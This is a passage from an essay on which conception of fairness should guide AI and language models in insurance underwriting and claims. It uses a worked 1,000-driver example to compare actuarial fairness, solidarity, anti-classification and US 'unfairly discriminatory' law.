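# Which conception of fairness should AI for insurance underwriting and claims follow?

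## How insurers set prices and settle claims, and where AI comes in

Insurance is a contract under which a person or business pays a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer agrees to pay for certain losses if they happen. Insurers sort customers at every stage, rejecting some applicants, charging some customers more than others, and refusing some claims. They have long used statistics for this, and they now also use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. People have long disputed whether this sorting is fair. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, note that the whole industry rests on discrimination in the neutral sense of treating different groups differently. Saying that an insurer discriminates therefore does little to show that it is unfair until someone specifies which differences between customers should affect their treatment.

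### Pooling, premiums and risk classes

Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 1 in 100 chance this year of a kitchen fire that costs 50,000. A household on its own faces either no bill or a bill of 50,000. Its expected loss, meaning the average amount an insurer expects to pay out for a policyholder over the policy period, is 500. If all 10,000 households join one pool, the insurer should see about 100 fires. Provided the fires are independent of one another, the count will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95 years out of 100, which puts the average cost per household between 400 and 600. Pooling leaves every household's expected loss where it was and removes most of the uncertainty. (Independence matters a lot here. A wildfire that burns down a whole town hits thousands of policies at once, and pooling within the town is then no help.)

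An insurer that charged exactly 500 for this policy would go out of business, because it has costs beyond the losses it covers. AIG's *Form 10-K*, the American insurer's annual report for 2025, lists the cost of handling losses, commissions and other costs of selling and servicing policies, interest, and general running expenses. Insurers add an amount called the loading to the expected loss to cover such costs and to allow for profit and bad years. With a loading of 150, the fire policy costs 650. Loadings can raise their own fairness questions. For example, a higher charge for customers who seldom shop around has nothing to do with their risk, and Frees and Huang distinguish such non-risk pricing from pricing by risk.

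Nobody can observe a person's expected loss directly, so insurers estimate it from rating factors, which are facts about the policyholder or the insured thing that change the premium, such as a driver's age. To take Frees and Huang's example, car insurers routinely charge younger drivers more but ignore whether a driver's hair is brown or red, presumably because that makes no difference to risk. People with the same values on all the rating factors make up a risk class, for example drivers under 25 with a sports car in the same town. The estimate is always for the class, so a careful 20-year-old pays a premium based on the average risk in their class until the insurer learns something that distinguishes them from the others.

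Actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, can use data to determine which facts predict losses. Whether insurers may use those facts as rating factors is a separate question, which Frees and Huang treat as a choice for society. The answer varies by country and by type of insurance. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as sex or race, for which law or ethics restricts treating people differently.

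Customers respond to prices, which limits how an insurer can set them. Adverse selection means that when low and high risks face the same price, low risks buy less cover and high risks buy more. If equal numbers of homeowners live on a hill and by a river, with expected flood losses of 100 and 900 respectively, a single price of 500 covers the total expected cost as long as everybody buys. But if the hill owners decide that 500 is a bad deal and leave, the insurer collects 500 from each river owner and expects to pay out 900. Moral hazard is a change in behaviour after the purchase, such as when a driver with full theft cover stops locking the car. Insurers counter it mainly with deductibles, the part of each loss that the policyholder still bears.

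### Accepting, pricing and settling

An insurer makes three decisions that raise questions of fairness, and the same conception need not suit all of them.

An insurer first decides whether to accept a risk. Frees and Huang, following the legal scholar Ronen Avraham, describe refusing to issue a policy because of some characteristic as the harshest form of insurance discrimination. Insurers can exclude people before they even apply, as American insurers did through redlining, when they stayed out of districts with high concentrations of African-Americans. Refusing to renew a policy and cancelling one belong in the same category. Restricting what a policy covers more or less belongs there too, as when an insurer limits disability cover for people whose disability stems from HIV.

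Underwriting covers both whether to insure someone and on what terms, including price. Companies treat admission and pricing as separate decisions, and AIG's annual report lists risk acceptance criteria and product pricing separately among the ways insurers compete. An insurer may admit people with various diseases to the pool and charge them more. Some object that cancer is nobody's fault and that the sick should not bear an extra burden. Others reply that admitting people with high expected costs raises the bill for everyone else in the pool.

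At underwriting, insurers fix the premium, the coverage and the deductible before they know whether a claim will occur, as Blier-Wong (2026) observes in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*. To settle a claim, by contrast, the claims handler has to establish whether the event happened as the customer describes it, whether the policy wording covers it, and how much the damage is worth. If the loss is genuine and covered, the policyholder has a contractual right to the money, however risky the class looked beforehand. Insurers still use prediction at this stage to score claims for likely fraud and to estimate what an open claim will eventually cost.

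### Conventional pricing models

The standard pricing tool is the generalized linear model, or GLM. In its usual insurance form it sets the logarithm of the expected loss equal to a weighted sum of rating factors:

log(expected loss) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a rating factor and each b is a weight that the actuary estimates from past claims. Because of the logarithm, the factors' effects on the price multiply. If the base figure is 400, the multiplier for young drivers is 1.5 and the multiplier for parking in a garage is 0.9, a young driver with a garage gets 400 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 540. Actuaries often fit one GLM for the expected number of claims and another for the average claim size, then multiply the results. For example, 0.05 claims a year at 8,000 each also gives 400. GLMs appeal to both regulators and actuaries because anyone can see how each factor changes the price.

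Gradient-boosted trees give up some of that legibility for accuracy. The method fits a small decision tree (is the driver under 25? is the car over ten years old?), fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The sum of the trees can capture combinations of factors that an actuary would have to identify and add to a GLM by hand. Blier-Wong reports that insurers already fit boosted trees and neural networks to their portfolios for pricing and related tasks. Newer models pretrained on large collections of tables have not consistently outperformed boosted trees on insurance data. Allstate, an American car and home insurer, runs 250 analytical models that can generate 100 million quotes, according to CIO Dive (2026).

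### What language models do at insurers

All these models need columns of numbers and categories, but much of an insurer's information is text. Actuaries rely on diagnosis codes, amounts and dates, while claims also produce medical records, adjusters' notes and phone transcripts (Lieberthal, 2026, *LLMs for unstructured claims data*). A language model can turn this text into columns. Blier-Wong describes how it could extract roof age, building material and occupancy from an inspection report for use in an ordinary pricing model. It could also convert a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the pricing model would use the whole list as input. Blier-Wong and a co-author fitted a GLM to embeddings of policyholder descriptions and found that it performed better than the conventional GLM, especially with little data.

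The conversion step can introduce errors that matter to customers. A claimant's description of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's opinion are three different facts. Blier-Wong warns that if the model records all of them as a confirmed diagnosis, the loss estimate can no longer reflect the differences between them. Language models can also invent details or give different answers to the same request.

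Insurers mostly describe using language models in underwriting to read documents. AIG's tool, AIG Assist, does the first review of submissions, the documents brokers send when seeking cover for a client. According to Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025*, it extracts the data, organizes the documents and flags key risk information for the underwriter. Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026) reports that AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, told analysts that Lexington, an AIG subsidiary, had hoped to reach 500,000 submissions by 2030 and has already passed 370,000. Zaffino also described AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, which give underwriters advice based on past cases and arguments against their decisions. AIG also used language models to determine whether a portfolio of business from the broker Amwins fitted the risk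 appetite of a new syndicate at Lloyd's of London. That comes close to deciding whether to accept a risk, though for a block of business rather than one applicant.

Aviva, a British insurer, uses AI on more personal material. It announced a tool that summarises family doctors' reports for underwriters of individual life insurance (Aviva, 2025), then extended it to critical illness cover (Aviva, 2026). Underwriters still make the decisions, and their reviews take about half as long. But they now rely largely on the summary, so if it omits a recovery or overemphasises an old symptom, it could change the price even though the model doesn't set it.

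Travelers, a large American property and casualty insurer, has built its own model. Travelers (2026) announced TravelersLLM on June 30, 2026. The company trained it on more than 3 million insurance documents and uses it for underwriting analysis, research and model development, and access to decades of institutional knowledge. Travelers reports that the model consistently beat commercially available models on tens of thousands of insurance questions, but published no scores with the announcement. A model trained on a company's own files presumably picks up the company's habits, good or bad, along with its expertise.

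AI models come closest to making decisions in claims. Allianz, the German insurer, launched its Insurance Copilot in 2024 for car claims in Austria and later extended it to property claims. The tool summarises the file, analyses images, compares the claim with the policy and invoices, flags discrepancies and suggests next steps, but the claims handler makes the final decision. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a more automated system, Project Nemo, which has handled small claims for spoiled food in Australia since July 2025. Seven AI agents, each with its own task, take less than five minutes to plan the work, protect the data, check the cover, compare the claim with weather records, look for fraud, work out the payout and write up the result. A human then makes the payment decision.

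"By design, payout decisions are never automated," an Allianz executive says of Nemo. That is not the rule for every Allianz product. In German pet insurance the company processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 fully automatically, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and sent a case to a human expert when the system was uncertain. (Allianz speaks of text recognition and "AI models" there, which need not be language models.)

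Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, tested how well a language model can recommend what to do about a claim. They further trained a small open model on an insurer's historical warranty claims, then had it write the corrective action given the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault. Its answer nearly matched the action on record in about 80% of the cases they evaluated, and it did substantially better than general-purpose commercial models. Because the test compared its answers with past practice, a model that reproduced an unfair habit of the claims department would have scored well.

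Customers also increasingly deal directly with AI. Travelers' voice assistant, built with OpenAI's models, takes calls from people reporting car damage, answers questions about their policy and helps them decide whether to file a claim. Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, said in April 2026 that an AI was selling one product in three states and "closing policies", according to CIO Dive. Allstate plans to launch a personal assistant for customers in early 2027. Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, adds that it will work with assistants customers already have, so one AI may soon send some insurance applications to another.

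It is hard to judge how typical these companies are. *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 64% of the reported uses were internal and 36% were customer-facing.

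None of the insurers above reports letting a language model set a premium. Their accounts are promotional and contain figures on speed and volume, but no error rates for different groups of customers. Zaffino spoke of agents analysing submissions in a way "that's not biased in any way". The meaning of "not biased" depends on the conception of fairness used, and a small example illustrates the differences.

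### A worked portfolio

The 1,000 drivers in the table and all the numbers are invented. Half the drivers belong to group A and half to group B, which stand for a protected trait such as sex or race. Some of the drivers work in construction, which an insurer may lawfully ask about. Each driver's expected yearly loss is 400, plus 100 for working in construction and 200 for being in group B. The example adds these amounts to keep the arithmetic easy, although a typical GLM would multiply, and it includes no loadings.

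| Group | Works in construction | Drivers | Expected yearly loss per driver | Expected yearly loss, all drivers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | No | 400 | 400 | 160,000 |
| A | Yes | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| B | No | 100 | 600 | 60,000 |
| B | Yes | 400 | 700 | 280,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **550 (average)** | **550,000** |

To break even, the insurer must collect 550,000, or 550 per driver on average. The average expected loss is 420 in group A and 680 in group B. The group itself accounts for 200 of this 260 gap, and occupation accounts for the other 60, because 80% of group B works in construction, compared with 20% of group A. Occupation therefore also helps predict a driver's group. An insurer that knows only that a driver works in construction would be right 80% of the time if it guessed group B.

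People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about what these drivers should pay. Actuarial fairness is the view that each premium should match the policyholder's expected loss. Solidarity is the view that lower risks should pay part of the cost of higher risks. Anti-classification is the view that an insurer must not use a protected trait as an input to a decision. Some who hold this view also object to proxy discrimination, in which a permitted factor affects the price partly because it reveals a protected trait. Demographic parity requires equal average premiums or decisions across protected groups. Conditional demographic parity requires equal average premiums across groups only among people with the same legitimate rating factors. Calibration within groups requires that people who pay the same premium have the same average loss in every group.

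## Actuarial fairness: paying according to expected loss

Actuarial fairness is the easiest of these views to turn into a price list. In the worked portfolio, each driver pays the expected loss of their class, so the premiums are 400, 500, 600 and 700. The general formula for the actuarially fair premium is

E[Y | X, D]

Y is the policyholder's loss over the policy period, X is the set of permitted rating factors (here, whether the driver works in construction), and D is the protected trait (here, group A or B). E means "average" and the vertical bar means "given", so the formula gives the average loss among people with these rating factors and this trait. Each class covers its own expected losses, so on average no money flows from one class to another.

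The "fair" in "actuarially fair" comes from games of chance, where it describes a bet on which neither side gains on average. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the term in this sense in an influential 1963 article on medical care. He imagined an insurer that charges the average medical cost and pays whatever the bills turn out to be, and argued that anyone who dislikes risk gains from buying at that price. Whether a price is fair in this sense is a matter of arithmetic. *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024) gives the example of a policy that pays 50 euros with probability 0.18, 100 euros with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Its fair price is 0.18 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 10 euros.

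Whether it is just to charge someone 10 euros is a separate question from whether 10 euros matches their expected loss, but people easily confuse the two. *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (Daniels, 1990) describes insurers who argued that keeping people at risk of HIV in the pool was "actuarially unfair, and therefore unfair" to everyone at low risk. The step from "actuarially unfair" to "unfair" needs an argument. In *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, Landes (2015) starts from the industry's own definition and asks in what sense, if any, it concerns fairness.

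### Treating like risks alike

One argument from equality starts with the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. In setting a premium, two people are alike when their expected losses are alike, so people should pay according to their expected losses.

Almost any price list can satisfy the almost universally accepted principle that like cases deserve like treatment. An insurer that charged every driver twice their expected loss would treat like risks alike. So would one that charged 700 to the drivers who cost 400 and 400 to the drivers who cost 700. Hanák (2024), in *Have actuaries been fair in their services?*, objects to defining actuarial fairness as the same price for the same risk, and both of these insurers would meet that definition without charging drivers their expected loss. To arrive at prices of 400, 500, 600 and 700, one must add that prices should differ by exactly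 as much as expected losses do.

The claim that two customers are alike when they have the same expected loss is the point in dispute. Someone who favours a flat price can reply that two drivers are alike because they need the same cover for the same roads, and that charging both 550 also treats them alike.

### Which class is a person's own?

The argument also takes for granted that each person has one expected loss. Take a driver in group A who works in construction. Depending on what the insurer looks at, this driver belongs to any of four classes:

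| What the insurer looks at | The driver's class | Average loss in the class |
|---|---|---:|
| Nothing | All 1,000 drivers | 550 |
| Group only | 500 drivers in group A | 420 |
| Occupation only | 500 construction workers | 660 |
| Both | 100 construction workers in group A | 500 |

All four averages are correct. If the insurer also asked about night driving, the last class might split into 50 drivers who cost 430 and 50 who cost 570, and the driver's "own" risk would change again. One person belongs to many classes with different averages, and no fact about the person determines which average is theirs. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Heras and colleagues raise it when they present Landes's questions about how anyone could assign a risk to an individual.

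Insurers could use the narrowest class their data can support, but how narrow that is depends on what data they have chosen to collect. Pantin (2025) points out in *Premium Justice* that insurers stop refining their classes once the extra accuracy no longer pays for itself, so a commercial decision about data determines what counts as a customer's own risk. The narrowing also has no obvious stopping point. If a model could predict exactly who would crash, the actuarially fair premium would equal the damage and there would be nothing left to insure. Boosted trees trained on hundreds of variables are far from that, but they move insurers closer to it.

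Heras and colleagues accept that there is no free-standing risk for a premium to match. They regard actuarial risks as conventions, which regulators help to set by deciding which rating factors are legitimate and how far insurers' estimates may differ. Published forecasts of Japanese women's life expectancy in 2070, for example, differ by 11 years. On their account, a price is fair if it suits both sides and both are equally uncertain about the insured event when they agree to it. This definition is clear, but it no longer favours charging by expected loss, because drivers who knowingly agreed to a flat 550 would also be paying a fair price.

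Some classifications are still better than others. An insurer that uses both factors predicts losses better than one that uses neither. But better prediction doesn't show that the driver owed 500 all along.

### Paying for other people's risk

Many defenders of actuarial fairness are more concerned with preventing subsidies than with equality. They hold that nobody should have to bear another person's costs in a voluntary contract. They argue that a low-risk policyholder who pays more than their expected loss is doing so, and that nobody should therefore pay more than their expected loss. Spencer Kimball, a legal scholar whom Pantin quotes, wanted insurers to charge each policyholder for the burden they shift to the fund, "no more and no less".

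At a flat price of 550, the 400 drivers in group A outside construction would each pay 150 more than their expected loss, and the 100 in construction would each pay 50 more. That moves 65,000 a year from group A to group B. Whether this is a subsidy depends on the baseline. If the insurer knows nothing about occupation or group, everyone's expected loss is 550 and nobody subsidises anybody. Heras and colleagues argue more generally that the complaint about involuntary transfers can be made equally well using any other estimate of risk. By the end of the year, drivers without accidents have always paid for drivers with them, because insurance exists to make that transfer.

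Ordinary commerce doesn't follow the principle either. Many shops charge a flat rate for delivery, although some customers live further away, and Pantin notes that buyers in general have no right to a price that matches the cost of serving them. In *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, Heath (2007) similarly objects that the two main defences of risk classification would give insurers far more freedom than businesses have in most other transactions.

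A libertarian can accept that consequence. In the version Pantin associates with the philosopher Robert Nozick, people are entitled to the benefits of their good luck, low-risk people may pool with one another, and whatever price results is just. The position is consistent, but anyone who adopts it has little ground for objecting to any inequality that voluntary trade produces. It also fits badly with compulsory cover, because a driver who must insure the car by law cannot simply decline to buy.

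The subsidy argument is much stronger when the loss is already known. Someone with a disease that will certainly cost 5,000 this year needs other people to pay a bill, whereas the households in the kitchen-fire example shared a chance of loss. Pantin argues that self-interested people have no reason to join a private pool to pay that bill, and that it makes more sense for governments to fund the help through taxes, but admits that legislatures often won't.

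### Would a shared price make the market unravel?

In 1985 the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, also quoted by Pantin, observed that attitudes to insurance pull in two directions, one towards assessing risks efficiently and the other towards spreading them. The best-known efficiency argument is about adverse selection. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, uses the "adverse selection spiral" to explain why insurers need to classify risks at all. Spelled out, the argument is:

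1. Customers know their own risk well enough to recognise a shared price as a bad deal.
2. Low risks who get a bad deal leave or buy less cover.
3. The insurer has to raise the price for everyone who remains, so the next-lowest risks leave too.
4. Eventually even high risks struggle to find cover, which is worse for everybody than unequal prices.
5. So insurers must be free to charge according to expected loss.

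Suppose every driver in the worked portfolio will pay up to 25% more than their expected loss to be insured. At a flat price of 550, group A drivers outside construction leave, because they would pay at most 500. The remaining 600 drivers cost an average of 650 each. At that price, group A's construction workers leave too, because they would pay at most 625. The price settles at 680, with only group B insured. If drivers will instead pay up to 40% more than their expected loss, group A drivers outside construction would pay up to 560, so everyone stays insured at 550.

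Rough classes can also be enough to keep low-risk drivers in the pool. If the insurer divided drivers only by group, charging one group 420 and the other 680, everyone willing to pay 14% above their expected loss would stay. Unfortunately, group is the protected trait, and it works better here than occupation. Dividing drivers only by occupation would keep everyone only if they were willing to pay 32% above their expected loss. Pantin concludes that adverse selection can justify rough classes, but gives insurers no reason to keep refining them once low-risk customers have stopped leaving.

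There is less evidence for spirals than their place in textbooks suggests. Pantin reports that they are surprisingly hard to find in real markets and suggests some reasons: people misjudge their own risk, can't easily work out whether a price is bad for them, and renew out of habit. A pricing rule that binds all insurers also stops rivals from attracting low-risk customers with a better offer. Those customers can then avoid the shared price only by buying less cover or none, and compulsory insurance limits their ability to do so.

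*Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities* (Hao, Macdonald and colleagues, 2016) collects estimates of the elasticity of demand for insurance, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The estimates are 0 to 0.2 for American health insurance, 0.35 to 0.50 for Australian health insurance, 0.66 for American term life insurance and 0.71 to 0.92 for American whole life insurance. Even at the highest estimate, a 10% price rise would reduce purchases by only about 9%.

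### Can adverse selection do good?

In *Insurance and adverse selection*, the actuary Thomas (2017) goes further and argues that a moderate amount of adverse selection is good for society. Thomas judges a market by its loss coverage, the share of the whole population's expected losses that insurance compensates. In a population of ten people who each risk losing one unit of money, eight might be low risks with a 0.01 probability of loss and two might be high risks with a probability of 0.04. Their expected losses would total 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.16.

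| Pricing | Who buys | Break-even price | Loss coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected loss | 4 low, 1 high | 0.01 and 0.04 | (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.04) / 0.16 = 50% |
| Shared price, moderate adverse selection | 1 low, 2 high | 0.03 | (1 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04) / 0.16 = 56% |
| Shared price, severe adverse selection | 1 high | 0.04 | (1 × 0.04) / 0.16 = 25% |

With moderate adverse selection, insurance compensates more of the population's losses even though the price rises and only three people are insured instead of five, because the people who dropped out were unlikely to have losses. A higher price and fewer insured people are usually seen as signs of a market going wrong, and this is correct when adverse selection is severe.

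Hao and colleagues proved that if all risk groups have the same constant elasticity, a shared price raises loss coverage when the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is above 1. They also proved that if elasticities differ, a shared price won't lower loss coverage as long as low risks' elasticities are below 1 and high risks' elasticities are at least as large as low risks'. Published estimates suggest that low risks may often have elasticities below 1, although the studies behind the estimates don't closely match the model. Hao and colleagues know of no evidence on whether high risks are more or less sensitive to price than low risks.

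The argument works only if some high-risk people go without insurance when the price equals their expected loss. That is realistic for life insurance, since only 44% of American households have an individual policy. But in the worked portfolio, if drivers will pay up to 25% more than their expected loss, all of them buy at the actuarially fair price. Loss coverage therefore starts at 100%, and a flat price cuts it to 340,000 / 550,000, or 62%. Loss coverage also doesn't measure who pays for whom, so the argument will not persuade anyone who objects to the subsidy itself.

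Still, Thomas seems right that commentators exaggerate the danger in many markets. Even a real spiral would prove only that a shared price was unworkable in that market, not that low-risk customers deserved their discount.

### Sharing the benefit equally

Pantin finds all these defences wanting and proposes another, which looks at what customers gain from insurance as well as what they pay. Someone who would pay up to 560 for cover and gets it for 550 gains 10. Suppose again that drivers will pay up to 40% more than their expected loss. Their gains are then as follows:

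| Class | Gain at a flat 550 | Gain at the actuarially fair price |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, not in construction | 10 | 160 |
| A, in construction | 150 | 200 |
| B, not in construction | 290 | 240 |
| B, in construction | 430 | 280 |

The total gain is 220,000 either way. Pantin argues that the members of a pool create this gain together, so none has a better claim to it than the others, and the more equal division is fairer. This is an egalitarian argument for charging high risks more, which egalitarians usually oppose.

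The argument measures well-being by willingness to pay, which partly reflects how much money people have. If the goal is equal benefit, the insurer would also have to go further than charging each driver their expected loss. To give every driver the same gain of 220, it would have to charge 340, 480, 620 and 760, so high risks would pay more than they cost. Pantin concedes that applying the argument rigorously to race, sex or genetics would be "difficult to stomach".

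### Unchosen risks, unexplained factors and past injustice

Under actuarial fairness, the extra 100 for working in construction and the extra 200 for being in group B have the same justification: both match higher expected losses. Many people see a difference. Frees and Huang list control among the features that make a rating factor acceptable, and luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are fair only if they result from choices, would object to the extra 200. Pricing chosen risks also gives people a reason to reduce them. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014), in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, give this as one reason for letting insurers discriminate.

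However, it is hard to tell which risks people choose. Avraham and colleagues note that smoking, diet and exercise can reflect addiction, habits formed in youth or growing up poor. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that a premium based on a person's choice can still depend on what other people choose. For example, a cautious driver who buys a sports car for its looks pays a premium based on how other sports-car owners drive.

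Banning every unchosen factor could also backfire. Pantin imagines poor families in modest homes beside fire-prone land and rich families in inherited mansions far from it. If insurers could use neither location nor home value, the poor families would save on fire risk but lose the discount for having a cheap house. A ban on location alone would help them. This problem is becoming pressing because, as Chalkias (2025) observes in *That's Not Fair*, risk-based premiums become unaffordable for many people in exposed areas as extreme weather causes greater losses.

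In her 1997 article *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman discussed some insurers' refusal to sell health and life cover to battered women. A woman whose partner beats her may well have higher expected medical costs, so refusing her or charging her more could be actuarially sound. In Pantin's summary, Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth, however accurate the statistics are. Frees and Huang cite a practical objection as well, that women who fear losing their insurance may avoid doctors and the police.

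The formula for the actuarially fair premium also includes in X any permitted factor that improves the prediction of losses, whether or not anyone knows why it works. Credit scores predict car insurance claims very well, but American policymakers resisted them because nobody had a clear causal explanation for why people in debt should pay more to drive, according to research by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat that Heras and colleagues cite. Even a causal explanation may not make a factor acceptable. Night driving plausibly causes accidents, yet only 30% of Americans considered it a legitimate factor, since it penalises people who work night shifts. Requiring proof of causation would also be very demanding (it took decades to establish that smoking kills). But insurers should worry about unexplained factors out of self-interest, because they can't tell when a factor will stop working if they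 don't know why it works.

The most serious objection to actuarial fairness is that accurate prices pass on the effects of past injustice. Suppose group B's extra 200 arises because a city confined the group to certain districts and then neglected the roads there. The premium of 700 is still accurate. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people who are responsible for an injustice cannot cite the resulting statistics to justify their own lower premiums. This principle doesn't cover later members of group A who had no part in the neglect. A defender of actuarial fairness can add that cheaper insurance wouldn't mend the roads. That is true, but until the roads are mended, the people who have to drive on them pay for the damage through higher premiums.

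An accurate premium can also reflect an injustice by the insurer itself. Expected loss is what the insurer expects to pay out. If claims handlers habitually paid group B 10% less than it was owed, a model fitted to past payments would lower the premium for group B's construction workers from 700 to 630. The new premium would be actuarially fair even though the underpayment continued.

Moving away from these prices makes premiums less accurate. In the worked portfolio, each of the four premiums occurs in only one group, so a driver's premium reveals their group. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) proves that insurers can limit how much premiums reveal about group membership without losing accuracy, but only up to a threshold. Stricter limits make premiums fit expected losses less well.

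### The "unfairly discriminatory" standard in American law

Heath defends a limited right to underwrite, under which insurers may generally follow expected loss, but the law may make specific exceptions when other important social goods are at stake. American law roughly fits this view, although its exceptions are patchy.

Texas, California, Florida, Connecticut and other states forbid insurance rates that are "unfairly discriminatory". The phrase usually has an actuarial meaning, although it sounds like civil rights law. Under a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state regulators, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if, allowing for practical limitations, price differences fail to reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. For individual life and disability insurance, the reinsurer Gen Re similarly says that insurers cannot legally treat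 the same risks differently, but can charge different premiums when sound actuarial principles and reasonably anticipated experience justify them. Gen Re reads the rules as requiring insurers to discriminate by risk.

An insurer would violate this standard if, for no reason, it charged one construction worker in group B 700 and an otherwise identical one 650. The standard would allow it to charge group B 200 more than group A, unless a separate rule forbade using the group. Such rules exist but leave large gaps. Federal law stops health insurers from pricing by pre-existing conditions or genetic information. According to Pantin, however, no federal law prevents insurers in general from discriminating by race, religion, sex or national origin. Gen Re says that insurers can't discriminate by race or religion even when the statistics support it, but Avraham and colleagues surveyed state laws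 for their 2014 article and found explicit bans on using suspect traits "quite rare".

The standard also gives low-risk policyholders less than full actuarial fairness would. As the legal scholar Tom Baker has pointed out, they have no legal right to a premium that accurately reflects their risk. An insurer must be able to justify the distinctions it draws, but it doesn't have to look for distinctions that would lower a careful driver's premium.

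## Solidarity: sharing the cost of unequal risks

Lawmakers can go beyond denying low-risk customers a right to their discount and make them pay part of the cost of insuring higher-risk customers, which is what supporters of solidarity want. The term is confusing because people also use it for the sharing in any insurance pool, even one where each customer's premium equals their own expected loss.

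### Three kinds of solidarity

Chance solidarity means that people who face equal risks share the losses that happen to fall on some of them. In the kitchen-fire example, the households without a fire paid for those that had one. Risk solidarity means that people with low expected losses pay part of the cost of covering people with high expected losses. Income solidarity means that better-off people pay more for the same cover, whatever their risk.

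Chance solidarity is compatible with actuarial fairness. If two construction workers in group B each pay 700 and only one crashes, the other's premium helps pay for the repairs, but both paid exactly their expected loss. Risk solidarity conflicts with actuarial fairness by definition, and income solidarity conflicts with it because income rarely corresponds to risk. If the drivers in the worked portfolio earned 27,500 on average, an insurer could collect the 550,000 it needs by charging everyone 2% of their income. A driver earning 20,000 would then pay 400, and a driver earning 40,000 would pay 800, which is more than anyone's expected loss in the portfolio.

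In *Mutuality and solidarity*, Wilkie calls it "mutuality" when members of a pool pay according to the best estimate of the risk they bring, and "solidarity" when they share losses in any other way. Wilkie considers compulsion essential to solidarity, so solidarity suits the state better than a private insurer. Avraham (2021) similarly associates cross-subsidies with social insurance and profit with private insurance.

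The actuaries De Wit and Van Eeghen worked out how to measure the sharing in a pool. They split the variance of losses, which measures how widely losses spread around their average, into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | risk)] + Var(E[Y | risk])

The first part is the spread due to luck among people with the same risk, and the second is due to differences in risk. Suppose each driver in the worked portfolio has at most one crash a year and every crash costs 10,000, so an expected loss of 550 means a 5.5% chance of crashing. The total variance is then 5,197,500. Differences between the four classes account for only 18,500 of it, or 0.4%. By this measure, an insurer that moved from a flat price to actuarially fair prices would keep more than 99% of the sharing.

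That understates the dispute, because luck partly evens out over the years, while a driver who overpays by 150 does so every year. If drivers stayed in the same classes for 40 years, differences in risk would account for an eighth of the variance in their total losses.

De Wit and Van Eeghen also split the risk part according to what the insurer knows. An insurer that knows nothing about its drivers pools the whole 18,500. If it learns their occupations and prices by occupation, the drivers bear 12,100 individually and 6,400 stays in the pool. So every new factor that improves an insurer's predictions reduces risk solidarity, even if no one intends it to.

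### From broad pools to individual prices

Insurers have been adding such factors for a long time. According to a history published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people in the industrial era justified very broad pools on the grounds that no one knew who would suffer. During the twentieth century insurers gathered more data and divided customers into finer classes, though they still thought of each class as a group of similar people. American casualty actuaries came to see fairness as matching the premium scientifically to the individual's risk. Disputes over particular rating factors began in the 1980s, well before machine learning let insurers score each customer separately.

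People who don't know which of them is riskier can all accept a flat price out of self-interest, so a flat price doesn't show that insurance was originally about solidarity and that actuaries undermined it. Once they do know, the people at low risk need some other reason to keep paying the flat price.

### One price for 1,000 drivers

Community rating requires insurers to charge everyone in a community the same price regardless of individual risk. In the worked portfolio, that price is 550. Group B's construction workers each save 150 compared with the actuarially fair price, and group B's other drivers each save 50. As the previous section showed, group A pays for these savings, at a total cost of 65,000 a year.

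The flat price also moves 55,000 a year from drivers in other jobs to construction workers. The two totals overlap, because most of the money goes from group A drivers outside construction to construction workers in group B. Someone who supports a flat price because it undoes a disadvantage of group B may have no view on whether office workers should subsidise construction workers, which it also makes them do.

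### People who need cover most

The argument for solidarity is clearest in health insurance, where basing premiums on health may leave the people who most need treatment unable to afford cover. *Premium Justice* defends risk-based pricing in general, but offers a way to reconcile a flat health premium with actuarial fairness. If people bought cover before birth, when nobody knew who would inherit which genes, everyone would have the same expected loss and a flat price would match it. The flat premium would then be a form of chance solidarity, even though it looks like risk solidarity between adults.

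This thought experiment justifies too much. Before birth, almost everything about a person's future is a matter of luck, including whether they will have a reckless temperament or a well-paid job. The same reasoning would therefore support charging all drivers the same premium, and perhaps equal incomes. Also, adults who already know they are healthy never agreed to the imaginary contract.

Funding the help through taxes, as Pantin prefers, also lets governments aim it at people who are short of money. Community rating instead subsidizes people at higher risk, whatever their income. Under the flat price, a cleaner in group A who earns 20,000 would pay 150 extra and a site manager in group B who earns 80,000 would save 150, so the poorer person would subsidize the richer one.

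Supporters of insurance rules reply that the tax-funded help may never arrive. *Premium Justice* points out that regulators can restrict pricing without waiting for a deadlocked legislature, and that voters notice a subsidy inside a premium less than they notice a tax. Pantin worries that this low visibility makes the transfer less democratic, but accepts that the case against risk-based pricing is strong where regulating private insurance is the only feasible way to meet basic needs. That seems right, because a person who can't get treatment this year gains little from a better tax policy that nobody will pass.

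### Unchosen risks and careless drivers
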